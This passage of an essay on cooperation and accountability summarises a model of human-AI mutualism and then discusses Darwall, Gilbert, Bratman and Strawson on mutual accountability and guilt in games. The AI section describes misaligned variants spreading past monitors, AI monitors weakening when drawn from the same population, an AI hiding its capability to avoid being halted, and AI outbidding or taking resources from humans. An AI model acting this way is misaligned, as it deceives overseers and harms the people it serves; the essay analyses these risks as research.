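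Basu also acknowledges that Rawls's distinction between motives still holds. Her rational citizens keep their cooperative habits as long as they expect to benefit in the long run, and she does not argue that their democracy is as good as one built on principle.

### A partner who no longer needs the other

Basu's citizens protect one another because each may need the rest. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) considers a relationship in which one party gradually stops needing the other. Some economists, legal scholars and heads of AI companies have hoped that humans and AI systems will stay on good terms because each has something to offer the other. Mohseni asks whether such a *mutualism*, biologists' term for a relationship that benefits both partners, could last if AI became far more capable than humans.

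His argument uses two benchmarks. The *baseline* is how well off each party would be if the two had never met. The *disagreement point* is how well off each would be if they failed to agree now. A mutualism has to leave both above their baselines, but bargaining guarantees each only its disagreement point. If the stronger party can take land or energy from the weaker, the weaker party's disagreement point may be well below its baseline. It can then gladly accept a deal that leaves it worse off than if the two had never met.

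The model has one unit of resources. Humans get a share *x*, and the AI, treated for now as a single party, gets the rest. The human payoff is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* is how productively humans use resources. Before AI, humans had all the resources and *s* was 1, so their baseline payoff is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. AI raises *s*, so humans can then match the baseline with a share of 1/*s*. If *s* is 2, they need half the resources.

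Two numbers describe the AI. Its *capability*, κ, is how much of its own goals it achieves per unit of resources. Its *independence*, θ, is the fraction of its productivity that remains if humans don't get enough to sustain their labour and institutions. An AI with θ = 0 can do nothing without humans, and one with θ = 1 does not need them. Mohseni infers an AI's goals from what it reliably does and makes no claim about its inner states.

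Suppose first that the AI gives no weight to human welfare. Let *s* be 2 and κ be 10, and suppose that humans need less than half the resources to keep working.

- With independence of 0.4, the AI achieves 4 if it takes everything and works alone. If it leaves half to humans and they cooperate, it achieves 5, so both can gain.
- With independence of 0.5, it achieves 5 either way and has nothing to gain from leaving them half.
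- With independence of 0.6, it achieves 6 alone. It would give up at most 40 percent of the resources for human help, and humans would get about 0.55, which is below their baseline.

If κ rises to 100, all the AI's figures are ten times larger and the comparisons give the same results. In *exchange*, the AI pays humans only for what they supply. In general, this can leave both the AI and humans above their baselines only if θ is less than 1 minus whichever is larger, the share that restores the human baseline or the share that keeps humans working.

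Competition between AIs can raise the human share, but only up to 1 − θ, because no AI will give up more for human help than that help is worth. Humans would still have a comparative advantage at something, but that doesn't guarantee them the resources they need. With independence of 0.6, for example, they account for 40 percent of the AI's productivity but need half of the resources.

Below 0.5, a deal that is good for humans is possible, but they may not get it. Suppose they would lose half of their baseline in a conflict. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would then offer them a share of only 19 percent, just enough to match their disagreement point of about 0.32. They would accept, and end up with half of what they had before AI. On Mohseni's illustrative path for the transition, the AI's growing bargaining power ends exchange mutualism about a quarter of the way along. The AI's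 independence alone would have ended it more than 60 percent of the way along.

Humans may also have leverage if they can hurt the AI. Let γ be the damage they could do if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the most the AI could produce. If the AI doesn't care about humans, they stay above their baseline only if (1 − θ) + γ is greater than the share they need. If θ is 0.7 and they need half, γ has to exceed 0.2. Damage of 4 units is then enough against an AI that could produce 10 (γ = 0.4), but not against one that could produce 100 (γ = 0.04). If threats are all that keeps humans above their baseline, the relationship is no longer a mutualism, because the AI would do better if there were no humans.

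### How much care would be enough

Once humans lose their leverage, they keep their baseline only if the AI cares about them. It could care about them without accepting that they have any right to make demands of it. Mohseni measures this care by a number α from 0 to 1, which he calls alignment. The AI gives weight α to the human payoff and 1 − α to its own goals.

Take a fully independent AI. By leaving humans the share they need, *x*ₕ, it gives up κ*x*ₕ of its own goals and gains their baseline payoff, *b*, as something it cares about. For the deal to be worth it, α*b* must be greater than (1 − α)κ*x*ₕ, which gives a lower bound:

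α ≥ κ*x*ₕ/(κ*x*ₕ + *b*).

With *s* still at 2, *x*ₕ is 0.5 and *b* is about 0.63. The lower bound on α is then 5/5.63, or about 0.89, if capability is 10, and 50/50.63, or about 0.99, if capability is 100. These bounds hold for any way of bargaining. An AI with all the bargaining power could choose the human share itself, and to choose a share that restores the baseline it would need an α of about 0.93 in the first case and 0.993 in the second.

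The figures depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs, so 0.89 is not a target for a real system. The important claim is that the requirement approaches 1 as capability grows. This holds only if the AI's goals are *insatiable*, meaning that the value it gets from one more unit of resources grows without limit relative to what that unit is worth to humans. If the AI could have enough resources to satisfy its goals, the requirement would stop rising.

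Mohseni tested how much this matters by solving the model at about 16,000 combinations of parameters. When the value of the AI's goals grew with its capability, about 42 percent of the combinations required an α of 0.9 or more. When the value did not grow with capability, no combination required an α that high. Exchange alone was enough in about 37 percent of combinations in both cases. The percentages reflect the parameter ranges he chose and are not probabilities, but they show that the need for near-perfect alignment depends heavily on the AI's goals being insatiable.

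### Keeping aligned systems aligned

So far we have considered a single AI, but in practice developers copy, modify and retire many systems. Mohseni assumes that variants spread faster when they keep more resources. An aligned variant is then at a disadvantage, because it gives some of its resources to humans.

Suppose aligned variants leave humans half their resources and misaligned ones leave nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability *q* and take a fraction σ of what it has. Misaligned variants spread if σ*q* is less than the share that aligned ones give up. If monitors catch 80 percent and take half, the expected loss is 0.4, which is less than 0.5, so misaligned variants spread. If monitors take three-quarters instead, the expected loss rises to 0.6, and misaligned variants die out.

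The problem is worse if the monitors are AIs from the same population, because detection then weakens as misaligned variants become more common. In the case with an expected loss of 0.6, misaligned variants die out if they start below about 17 percent of the population and take over if they start above that share. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside that population. Developers who retire a system and customers who stop using it also impose sanctions in his sense.

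The transition also involves the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell described. Humans who expect a worse deal from a later, more independent AI may halt its development while they can, even if both sides would have gained from continuing. A binding promise about how future gains will be shared would prevent this, but it would have to bind an AI that may later outthink whoever enforces it. Such promises are easier to obtain while humans still have leverage.

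A moderate amount of care doesn't necessarily help. In one of Mohseni's examples, humans halted wastefully in 65 percent of the situations he tried when α was 0, 86 percent when it was 0.8, 43 percent when it was 0.99, and none when it was 0.998 or more. At 0.8, the AI treats humans so well in the first period that they have more to lose by going on, but it still cares too little to protect them later.

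Halting at the right time also requires humans to know how capable the AI is. If they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a highly capable AI that values continuing has a reason to hide its ability, whether or not it is aligned. Humans then couldn't infer anything about its alignment from the concealment. Mohseni concludes that humans should not decide whether to halt an AI based on its capability alone.

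Some human groups may also fare much better than others. If several groups can supply what the AI needs, they underbid one another until each gets only its disagreement payoff. A group that controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as computing, does much better. In one calculation by Mohseni, an elite of 5 percent stayed above its baseline without any care from the AI until independence reached 0.92. Everyone else needed care from the AI, at an α of 0.81, when independence was only 0.5. They needed it because Mohseni assumed that they had less bargaining power than the elite and more to lose from conflict. With the elite's figures for both, they would have needed no care at an independence of 0.5 either.

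### Assumptions and objections

Mohseni assumes that human leverage will disappear and proves what follows if it does. He assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it will depend less on humans, bargain harder, face less potential harm from them relative to what it can produce, and be able to impose greater losses on them in a conflict. But if new tasks for humans keep appearing, AI might continue to depend on them.

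Biology has some apparent counterexamples, in which very unequal partners stay together for a long time. Mohseni replies that the stronger partner either still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. When the need ends, the weaker partner can disappear. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to do their essential work. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles had replaced them. Domesticated animals do persist, but on their owners' terms, which is not the kind of partnership people hope to have with AI.

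Growth may also mean that an AI gives up little by supporting humans. Mohseni agrees that this lowers the care required. If human productivity grew tenfold along with capability in the example above, a fully powerful AI would need an α of 0.93 at both capability levels, instead of 0.993 at the higher one. But an AI with no care for humans still loses something by leaving them even a small share. This objection challenges the premise that the AI's goals are insatiable. I think it is the most serious objection, because the argument for near-perfect alignment depends on that premise, which Mohseni allows may be false.

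An AI that doesn't need humans might leave them alone. Mohseni grants that humans would then keep their baseline, although the mutualism would end. They would end up worse off only if the AI wanted something they have. It could get this without attacking them, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials.

Others hope that law can sustain cooperation. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that a law all parties accept matters more than shared values, and the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have proposed giving AIs rights to hold property and make contracts. Mohseni answers that such rights support trade only while trade is worth more to the AI than defecting. Penalties help only while they are large relative to what the AI can produce. If law still binds the AI beyond that point, either someone is enforcing it or the constraint lies within the AI itself.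 The enforcer may be another AI, in which case it matters whether that AI cares about humans.

Mohseni counts an internal constraint as a form of alignment, but α measures only how much weight the AI gives to human welfare. An AI might instead obey the law because it recognises that it owes this to humans, and the model has no separate term for that motive.

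## What it means to be accountable to one another

Suppose Tom doesn't bring the baker his flour one Monday. The baker had a claim to the flour, which Tom had acknowledged and planned his week around. The baker protests, and Tom replies with an excuse, a justification or an apology. They then repair the relationship or end it. The baker's protest calls for a reply, unlike retaliation in a repeated game, which it can resemble from the outside.

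### A foot on a gouty toe

Suppose a man is standing on your gouty toe. In *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, Darwall (2007) compares two ways of giving him a reason to get off. The first is to get him to feel sympathy, so that he wants your pain to stop. He would then see your pain as a bad thing that anyone who can end it has a reason to end, and he happens to be well placed to do so. You might not have to speak to him, since a whimper could be enough.

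Or you could demand that he move. You might do this as the person whose toe he is standing on, as a member of a community that demands it of everyone, or as both. He can accept the demand as a reason to move only if he accepts that you have the authority to make it. Then he must also accept that you will have grounds for complaint if he stays where he is.

A reason of this kind is a *second-personal reason*, one that exists because someone has the authority to demand the act of you. Darwall defines it together with three other concepts, which apply to Tom and the baker as follows:

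- *Authority*: the baker has authority over Tom in some matter if Tom has a second-personal reason to comply with the baker's valid claims, and must answer to him for complying.
- *Valid claim*: a claim is valid if it lies within the baker's authority, so that it gives Tom a second-personal reason and some responsibility to the baker.
- *Accountability*: Tom is accountable to the baker if the baker has the authority to make some valid claim on him.
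- *Second-personal reason*: Tom has one if his reason consists in, or comes from, a valid claim by someone with authority over him, to whom he must answer.

Each definition uses the others, and Darwall thinks nothing outside the circle could replace them. He infers that premises without these concepts cannot establish a conclusion that contains them. The village might be much better off if millers kept their agreements, but that alone would not give the baker any authority over Tom. *Darwall on Second-Personal Ethics* (Stern, 2014) reports another of Darwall's examples, an expert in Chinese cooking. You would cook a better meal if you followed all his instructions, but he has no standing to insist that you do.

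Darwall also imagines a man who never steps on anyone's feet and treats this rule as more important than any other, but denies that he is accountable to anyone, even God, for following it. He doesn't think other people have any right to his restraint, so on Darwall's view he respects the rule without respecting them as persons.

Similarly, anyone who accepts the premises of a valid argument should not deny its conclusion, but a stranger on a train has no standing to demand this of him. Two people trying to work something out together do have that standing with each other, and Darwall thinks they get it from having taken on a common goal.

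Once Tom acknowledges the baker's claim, he regards the matter as settled and does not compare prices in the next town every Monday. He treats the claim as what the legal philosopher Joseph Raz called an *exclusionary* reason, a reason to disregard certain other reasons. But the man who avoids feet on principle can treat his rule the same way without thinking that he answers to anyone.

### How acting together creates claims

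The baker's claim on Tom seems to come from their agreement, and the philosopher Margaret Gilbert has a theory of how agreements and other joint undertakings create claims. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert (2022) describes Marta and José, who are walking to the bank together. If José stops halfway, Marta has the standing to demand that he keep walking and to rebuke him for stopping. It is far from obvious that a bystander also has this standing. For Gilbert, saying that José owes it to Marta to keep walking just means that Marta has this standing. Even so, she might do better to ask him kindly whether something is wrong.

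José can't get out of the walk by announcing that he is going home, either. He needs Marta's agreement, unless they had some other understanding from the start. In Gilbert's contrasting case, Patty runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue and walks along with him. Patty can stop whenever she likes, because what they are doing together is walking for as long as it suits them both.

Gilbert explains all this by a *joint commitment*, which the parties make together and none can cancel alone. In the basic case, each openly expresses readiness to be committed with the other, and both know this. Marta and José must then act together as one person trying to get to the bank would. Since Marta helped settle what José ought to do, she can call him to order if he does something else.

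Private motives don't undo the commitment. Marta may secretly plan to start a quarrel halfway, and José may plan to complain about his knee, but on Gilbert's view getting to the bank is still their collective goal. The obligations are also not moral ones. Two burglars who have agreed to rob a shop owe it to each other to do their parts, although it would be wrong for either to do his part or demand that the other do his. If this is right, Ada is answerable to the baker too, since she told him she would deliver. Unlike Tom, she doesn't acknowledge this. *Tomasello on “we” and the sense of obligation* (2020) explains how the psychologist Michael Tomasello traces the human sense of obligation to joint commitment.

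The philosopher Michael Bratman denies that people owe each other anything simply because they act together. In *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together*, Bratman (2022) replies to Gilbert by distinguishing what acting together is from what people who act together normally owe each other. On his account, Marta and José walk together if their plans are connected in the following way. Each intends that they walk to the bank, partly by way of the other's intention. They intend their detailed plans to fit together, they adjust to each other as they go, and each one's intention lasts only as long as the other's.

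Two people could do all this without having any claims on each other. Usually they do have some, for instance because Marta assured José that she would come and he relied on it. But her obligation then comes from a moral principle about assurance, and Bratman thinks anyone who appeals to such a principle has to defend it.

Bratman's and Gilbert's accounts disagree about the insincere walkers. Bratman holds that they have no shared intention, because their individual intentions would explain why the walk breaks down but not how they get to the bank. He allows that each may deserve criticism if the agreement created obligations. So Bratman's account is better for predicting what such people will do, while Gilbert's makes it easier to see why each could complain about the other.

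Mutual accountability is more common if Gilbert is right than if Bratman is. On Gilbert's view, most partners who have agreed to cooperate are answerable to one another, including many who would not admit it. Bratman's view allows partners to plan and work closely together out of self-interest alone, without being answerable to one another.

### Protest and reply

When Tom fails to deliver, the baker is likely to resent it. In a lecture on free will, *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson (1962) argued that such resentment responds to the other person's attitude. If someone treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt in a way you won't resent the accident. Resentment rests on a demand that people show one another some degree of goodwill or regard.

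Strawson called resentment, gratitude and similar responses *reactive attitudes*. They include the indignation a third party feels on the baker's behalf and Tom's own guilt. Strawson thought these attitudes go together in ordinary people, and that someone who resented his own injuries but never felt indignant about anyone else's would be morally abnormal.

Some replies to a protest leave the offender subject to the demand for regard. If he pleads that he didn't know, that somebody pushed him or that he had no alternative, he asks the injured party to see the injury differently, but not to stop regarding him as a responsible person. Tom might say that a flood had carried away the bridge, which is an excuse because he could not have delivered. Or he might say that he needed his cart to take an injured child to the doctor, which is a justification because he could have delivered but had a better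 reason not to. In both cases he claims that he did not disregard the baker.

Someone who has wronged another person without excuse or justification can apologise. On Strawson's account, someone who asks for forgiveness admits that the attitude he showed deserved resentment, and disowns that attitude. Someone who forgives accepts this and gives up the resentment. Darwall adds that a person who apologises or makes amends makes himself answerable to the person he wronged, and so recognises that person's authority.

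Tom can recognise that he is accountable to the baker just by offering an excuse, if he offers it because he thinks the baker is entitled to one. But Ada might offer the same excuse to keep a customer. Gilbert notes that people who say they cannot go on can usually expect their partners to let them off, whether or not they are telling the truth.

Other pleas suggest that the demand was inappropriate because the offender is, for example, a small child or severely mentally ill. People then tend to adopt what Strawson called the *objective attitude*, seeing him as someone to manage, treat, train or avoid. They may fear, pity or even love him, but they don't resent what he does. They can fight or negotiate with him, but they can't quarrel or reason with him. Strawson contrasted this with the *participant attitude* of people who are involved with one another and open to resentment and gratitude.

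People sometimes also adopt the objective attitude towards capable adults, as a matter of policy, out of curiosity or to escape the strain of being involved. Strawson doubted that anyone could keep this up for long. But partners in a modus vivendi need no more than this attitude, as long as they can predict each other and negotiate. Ada deals with the baker in roughly this way. She knows he gets angry when flour is late, and allows for it as she allows for rain.

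Strawson described the participant attitude more fully than he explained it. In *The Participant Attitude and the Moral Psychology of Responsibility*, Beglin (2024) reports wide agreement that Strawson's account is at best incomplete.

### Protest and punishment

Tom may find the baker's protest unpleasant, but the baker need not be trying to make him suffer. Darwall cites Adam Smith's view that a resentful person chiefly wants the offender to see that the person he injured did not deserve such treatment. Stern explains that Darwall takes from Strawson the idea that resenting someone even shows him a kind of respect, because it treats him as able to recognise a claim and act on it. Retaliation does not assume this ability, since tit for tat retaliated against computer programs in Axelrod's tournaments.

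People can also protest without any power over the offender. The retiring baker can't punish either miller by withholding orders, but he can still tell each of them that they have wronged him, and Tom will accept that this is true.

The same penalty can be a way of holding someone responsible or mere coercion. In Darwall's example, a sergeant orders a private to do ten push-ups. She thinks he is about to disobey, so she reminds him that she can put him in detention. If she has the authority to do this, she is telling him how she will hold him responsible, and her order is still his reason to do the push-ups, even if he could escape the detention. If she lacks the authority, she is only threatening him, although the detention would be just as long.

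Darwall, borrowing the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's terms, says that a legitimate order *obligates* a private, while a threat merely *obliges* him. Similarly, a boxer may respect his opponent's left jab without thinking it has authority over him.

After a breach, the injured party has a special standing to demand compensation, to waive it and to forgive. On Darwall's view, the right to punish belongs to the whole community, and the legal authorities exercise it in the community's name. The baker can excuse Tom from paying him, but he couldn't excuse a burglar from prison on his own. If he insists on compensation, the rule of law also requires him to go through the courts rather than enforce his claim himself.

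Kant defined a right as an authorisation to use coercion, and Darwall objects that this leaves out the duty to the person who holds the right. Pauer-Studer (2014) defends Kant in *Contractualism and the Second-Person Moral Standpoint*. She points out that he allowed only the state to exercise this coercion and argues that citizens in such a state can still be accountable to one another.

Strawson and Darwall both deny that punishment's good effects are enough to justify it as a way of holding someone responsible. A threat of detention, for example, might improve the private's behaviour whether or not he had done anything wrong. Their claim is part of a larger dispute about the right kind of reason.

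If Tom's reply doesn't satisfy the baker, the two of them may end the relation, which on Gilbert's account normally takes both of them. If Tom announces that he will not come any more, he breaks the commitment again. If the baker tells him not to bother next Monday and Tom accepts this, they have ended it together and neither is at fault.

### Care without accountability

Suppose the neighbour who supplies the baker with flour out of fondness sees that he is exhausted and holds it back one Monday to make him rest. She has acted entirely from care but ignored what he asked for.

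Stern reports that Darwall thinks care is always liable to become paternalistic, because it is concerned with what is good for people and can leave out what they ask for. Respecting their claims requires taking their point of view into account. Darwall also holds that people can demand respect for their dignity but not sympathy. If a man standing on your toe moves only because he pities you, he has not yet accepted that you were entitled to demand that he move.

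Stern doubts that obligation and sympathy are so separate. In his version of the example, one man is standing on another's foot and causing him great pain, and a passer-by could easily and safely stop it. The passer-by seems obliged to help, and the pain seems to be what obliges him. But on Darwall's account, the pain by itself gives him only the kind of reason that sympathy responds to. Darwall must therefore deny the obligation, explain how the pain supports a demand, or accept that some obligations don't depend on demands.

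Denying the obligation is implausible when help is so easy. Stern thinks that Darwall could instead point to the victim's resentment. If the passer-by walked on for no good reason, the victim could justifiably resent it, which suggests that the victim was entitled to demand help. Darwall made a similar argument after the philosopher R. Jay Wallace claimed that one person can wrong another without flouting any demand. Darwall replied that if the victim has a special ground for complaint, the victim must have had the authority to make a demand.

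Stern thinks this may reverse the order of explanation. Perhaps the victim can demand help because the passer-by would wrong him by walking on. The wrong would then already explain the obligation, and the demand would add nothing to it. Darwall insists that the demand does add something, because someone who ignores a valid demand also disrespects the authority behind it.

Animals are a harder case for Darwall. A sick dog can't demand that its owner take it to the vet, so Darwall supposes that the moral community makes the demand on its behalf. Stern objects that people would then have no obligations to the dog itself.

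These are good reasons to doubt that every moral obligation depends on someone's authority to make a demand. They are much weaker reasons to doubt what Darwall says about accountability. Even if the owner has an obligation to the dog, he is not accountable to the dog for it, and the dog is not accountable to anyone.

### What makes a demand valid

A robber can demand a wallet as firmly as the baker demands his flour, and Darwall's definitions alone can't establish that the robber lacks the authority to do so. By those definitions, his demand is invalid if he has no authority, and he has no authority if his victims have no second-personal reason to comply. But the definitions would be just as consistent if he had the authority and they had the reason. Circular definitions aren't always a fault. People understand *debtor*, *creditor* and *debt*, which also form a circle, but they can't tell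 from the definitions alone whether Tom is in debt.

Darwall looks for the answer in what people must take for granted whenever they make a demand. His argument about the sergeant has four steps:

1. By giving the order, she holds the private responsible for obeying it.
2. She can't sensibly do so unless he is able to see the reason for himself and hold himself to it. (Advice is different. A doctor may be right that a patient has reason to take his medicine, even if he will never see it.)
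3. She must therefore think of him as able to make the same demand of himself, from a point of view that both of them share.
4. She must also distinguish between ordering him and merely forcing him, and accept that it would violate his standing to force him without authority.

Darwall concludes that anyone who makes a demand presupposes that both parties share a basic authority simply because they can hold themselves and each other to account. Any other authority, such as the sergeant's or a court's, is genuine only if someone could justify it to the people under it in a way that respects that basic authority. The robber could not justify his demand to his victims in this way.

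In *Moral reasons of our own*, Lerm (2015) argues that Darwall has no acceptable account of what the validity of second-personal reasons consists in. People intuitively think that there are such reasons, but they also think that the reasons must be valid.

Pauer-Studer thinks that contractualism, the view that moral principles are those everyone could reasonably accept, can provide the missing foundation. Darwall is a contractualist too, but he thinks contractualism depends on the second-person standpoint. Pauer-Studer argues instead that people have authority to make demands on one another because of principles that equals could reasonably agree on. That would give the circle some support from outside. But Darwall holds that *reasonable* is itself a second-personal concept, and if he is right, the support comes from inside the circle.

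Obligations that nobody has voiced are another difficulty. Slave-owners wronged their slaves even in societies that did not demand the slaves' freedom. According to Stern, Darwall answers that nobody has to actually make the demand, as long as the moral community has the authority to make it. But this community is an ideal, and Stern asks how its demands can bind actual people any more than a contract they would have signed but never did.

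*Rights and the second-person standpoint* raises a dilemma for Darwall, who holds that a demand gives people a reason they would not otherwise have had, and that all moral obligation works this way. If a slave-owner was already obliged to free his slaves, it is hard to see what new reason he would get when somebody demanded it. If he was not, the slaves had no claim to freedom until somebody demanded it.

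According to Lerm, Darwall told an interviewer in 2009 that none of the criticisms had made him want to change anything fundamental. He does not say that his definitions alone would convince a sceptic. He points out that Hobbes's Foole and Hume's sensible knave can agree that morality purports to have this kind of authority but deny that it has any.

Darwall's argument applies to Ada only if she makes demands of her own. Suppose the baker pays her late. If she only raises her price to cover the risk of late payment, Darwall can't accuse her of inconsistency. He can if she tells the baker that he has wronged her, because she then claims a standing that she does not grant to the baker.

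### Unequal partners

Accountable partners don't have to be equal in rank. A sergeant may give orders to a private, but not the other way around. Darwall thinks they are still equal in the more basic authority that both have as persons.

The philosopher Gary Watson objected that Darwall's premises do not entail his conclusion that morality is a matter of equal accountability, and Lerm finds the objection convincing. A servant might hold himself to his master's orders and feel guilty when he disobeys, without thinking that he could hold his master to anything. Darwall could reply that a master who distinguishes orders from brute force must grant that the servant may object to brute force. This would give the servant at least one claim on his master, but the two would still be far from equally accountable.

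Darwall makes a similar argument about God. The seventeenth-century philosopher Samuel Pufendorf thought that moral obligations come from God's commands. According to Stern, Darwall replies that if God's authority is legitimate, people must have authority over themselves and therefore over one another. The step from authority over oneself to authority over one another looks doubtful for the same reason as in the servant's case.

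People have also lived by openly unequal codes. Stern describes Darwall's contrast between respect for persons and *honour*, which depends on social rank. Someone who fails to live up to his rank feels shame, and others hold him in contempt. If he fails to respect another person, he feels guilt, and others address their blame or resentment to him directly.

Accountability can be one-sided. Parents may have to answer to others for how they treat an infant, who can't yet answer for anything. The same can happen between capable adults. If Tom borrows Ada's cart, he may think he must answer to her for any damage, while she would feel no such responsibility if she borrowed his. They would be mutually accountable only if she accepted that she must answer to him too, though they wouldn't need equal power or the same claims on each other.

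## Whether the two differ in kind or in degree

An economist could accept this whole account of Tom's sense of answering to the baker and still deny that he and Ada are different kinds of partner. On this view, both add up the money and the future orders, but Tom also subtracts something for how bad he would feel about letting the baker down. Other people subtract smaller amounts for the same feeling.

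### Guilt as one more payoff

The biologist Robert Trivers suggested in 1971 that guilt evolved because it makes cheating less attractive. According to *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (2023), a cheat may gain materially but also suffers emotionally, and the suffering encourages him to cooperate whatever the material gain.

The scruple that cost players 3 points in the prisoner's dilemma was one example of this. More generally, let *g* be the number of points that a player loses in guilt by defecting on a partner who cooperates, and suppose that nobody feels guilty about defecting on a defector. A player's own payoffs are then:

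| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Player defects** | 5 − *g* | 1 |

Once *g* exceeds 2 for both players, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even if they meet only once. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium too, so players prone to guilt can still face an assurance problem. A player with a *g* of 3 does better to cooperate only if she thinks her partner is at least 50% likely to cooperate. With a *g* of 5, 25% is enough.

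Smaller amounts of guilt matter when the players meet repeatedly. Against a grim-trigger partner, the discount factor has to be at least (2 − *g*)/(4 − *g*) for cooperation to be worthwhile. That is 0.5 without guilt, about 0.33 if *g* is 1, 0.2 if *g* is 1.5, and 0 if *g* is 2. A little more guilt therefore makes up for a slightly shorter future, and vice versa, which is a strong reason to think the difference is one of degree. Ada is at 0, Tom is perhaps at 3, and most people may be between them. Tom would also defect for a large enough payoff. If the temptation rises to 11, he can defect, lose 3 points to guilt and still have 8.

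Modellers can treat care in the same way. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, gives each player her own payoff plus a fraction α of her partner's, where α measures altruism. With the standard payoffs, she does better to cooperate with a cooperator if α is above two-thirds, and with a defector if it is above a quarter. If α is 0.5, cooperating with a defector is worth 2.5 to her (half of his 5 points), while defecting is worth 1.5 (her own 1 point plus half of his 1). So a moderate amount of care stops mutual defection from being an equilibrium, which no amount of guilt can do. The fond neighbour might keep supplying a baker who never paid her, whereas Tom would feel free to stop. Hashidate adds that when players can't observe each other's altruism, cooperation depends more on what they believe about each other than on how altruistic they are.

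These models don't explain why anyone feels guilty. *Guilt in Games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2006) traces guilt to disappointed expectations. A player feels guilty if his choice leaves another player with less than she expected, and his guilt is proportional to the shortfall. A player who expects mutual cooperation expects 3 points. If her partner defects, she gets 0, so his guilt is 3 times his sensitivity to guilt. He cooperates if that sensitivity is at least two-thirds. If both players expect defection, neither can disappoint the other by defecting, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Battigalli and Dufwenberg prove more generally that when everyone moves at once and chance plays no part, guilt never removes an equilibrium in which no player randomizes.

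### Norms as equilibria that people approve of

Hume argued that such feelings could grow out of self-interest. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he described two men rowing a boat who keep time without having promised each other anything. Each gains by rowing as long as the other rows. Hume thought that the rules of property and promising arose in a similar way, because each person benefits from following them if others do too. A man who says "I promise" exposes himself to the penalty of never being trusted again if he breaks his word. People then come to approve of keeping promises because they sympathise with the public, which benefits from the practice.

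The economist Robert Sugden developed this view in *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (1986). Suppose carters at a narrow bridge follow the custom that whoever arrives first crosses first. Once nearly all follow it, each does best to follow it too, and each wants the carters he meets to do the same. If one pushes in, the carter who had to wait resents it. Others disapprove because they can imagine it happening to them. For Sugden, this is how a convention becomes a norm, and it can happen even if a different convention would have been better for everyone.

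The game theorist Ken Binmore takes a similar approach to fairness in *Natural Justice* (2005). Repeated games have many equilibria, and in his view a society's sense of fairness evolved to help people settle on one of them. People don't need an unselfish motive to stay there, because the equilibrium includes penalties for leaving. *The Evolution of Norms*, which derives social norms from rational behaviour, makes punishment part of the definition of a norm, so a rule has no binding force if breaking it is never punished.

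This definition seems too strong for Tom's last delivery. The retiring baker can't punish him, but Tom still doesn't think the delivery is optional. A conventionalist could reply that people generally do punish unreliable suppliers, and that Tom learned his attitude in that setting. Some people who follow a norm neither calculate like Ada nor feel bound like Tom. *The Rules We Live By* points to evidence that people sometimes obey norms without any obvious incentive or personal commitment, and often without thinking about it.

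Conventionalism gives a plausible history of accountability and explains why the norms that last are mostly ones that self-interest could support. But it relies on people disapproving of those who break a norm, and that disapproval may already involve a sense of accountability. A carter who finds the bridge blocked by a fallen tree loses as much time as he would if another carter pushed in ahead of him, but he doesn't resent the tree. If he resents the other carter because the man should have waited, he already thinks of himself as having a claim. The convention may explain how he came to think this, but it doesn't show that his thought was really about lost time.

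### The release test

If someone asked Tom why he was loading his cart, he would say he had promised the baker ten sacks. He would hardly say he was trying to avoid guilt. If that were his aim, a pill that prevented guilt would work as well as delivering the sacks, and it would leave him free to sell them in the next town. Tom would probably think taking the pill made things worse.

Guilt, unlike a toothache, also depends on what a person believes. Tom will stop feeling guilty about missing a flour delivery if he learns that his brother made it after all. In *What Are Moral Reasons?*, Darwall (2017) describes guilt as blame that people address to themselves. To feel guilty, Tom has to think that he did wrong, so the pain of guilt can't be what makes him think so.

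The guilt-cost game also ends too early. The round is over once Tom has taken his 8 points in the next town, but he would still think he owed the baker an explanation and some money. A modeller could add a penalty for leaving the debt unpaid and another for a careless apology. But to choose the penalties, the modeller would have to find out what Tom thinks he owes.

Now suppose the baker tells Tom on Sunday evening not to bother coming the next day. The price of flour, the state of the road and the number of future orders have not changed since that morning, but Tom is now free to stay at home. A defender of the payoff view can answer that one payoff has changed, because Tom would no longer feel guilty about staying at home. That is true, but he would no longer feel guilty because the baker has given up his claim.

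Battigalli and Dufwenberg's formula gives the right result here, because a baker who has released Tom no longer expects any flour, so Tom can't let him down. But an expectation can disappear without a release, or survive one. If the baker hears a false rumour that Tom has sold the flour, and resigns himself to having none, the formula implies that Tom would feel no guilt about staying at home, although he still owes the baker ten sacks. If the baker releases Tom but is sure he will come anyway, because he always does, the formula implies that Tom would feel as guilty about staying at home as if he had broken his word, although he would have wronged nobody.

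Only the baker can release Tom from his obligation. A rich stranger could pay Tom enough to make staying at home worthwhile, but Tom would still owe the baker. Ada would be satisfied if anyone guaranteed that she would lose nothing by staying at home. If the baker released her, it would matter to her only as news that he won't take his business elsewhere.

A modeller could repair the formula by subtracting guilt from Tom's payoff only if he fails to meet a claim that the baker hasn't waived. This would probably predict Tom's behaviour quite well, but the formula would now include the idea of a claim, so it would represent accountability without explaining it away. Many economists would be happy with this, since they use payoffs only to describe what people choose and take no view on why. In that sense accountability can be a payoff, but so can any other motive that affects choices, so calling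 it one doesn't settle whether Tom's motive differs in kind from Ada's.

The release test shows what Tom's motive is about, but it doesn't prove that the baker's claim is real. Perhaps Tom's parents taught him to believe in such claims because believers make good trading partners.

### The wrong kind of reason

If someone offers you a thousand pounds to believe that it is raining, the money gives you a reason to want the belief, but it isn't evidence of rain. Darwall thinks that trying to base accountability on its benefits is a mistake similar to treating the money as evidence. Blaming Tom might make every miller in the district more punctual. That is a reason to want the baker to blame him, but it doesn't show that Tom did anything blameworthy or that the baker has the authority to demand an answer.

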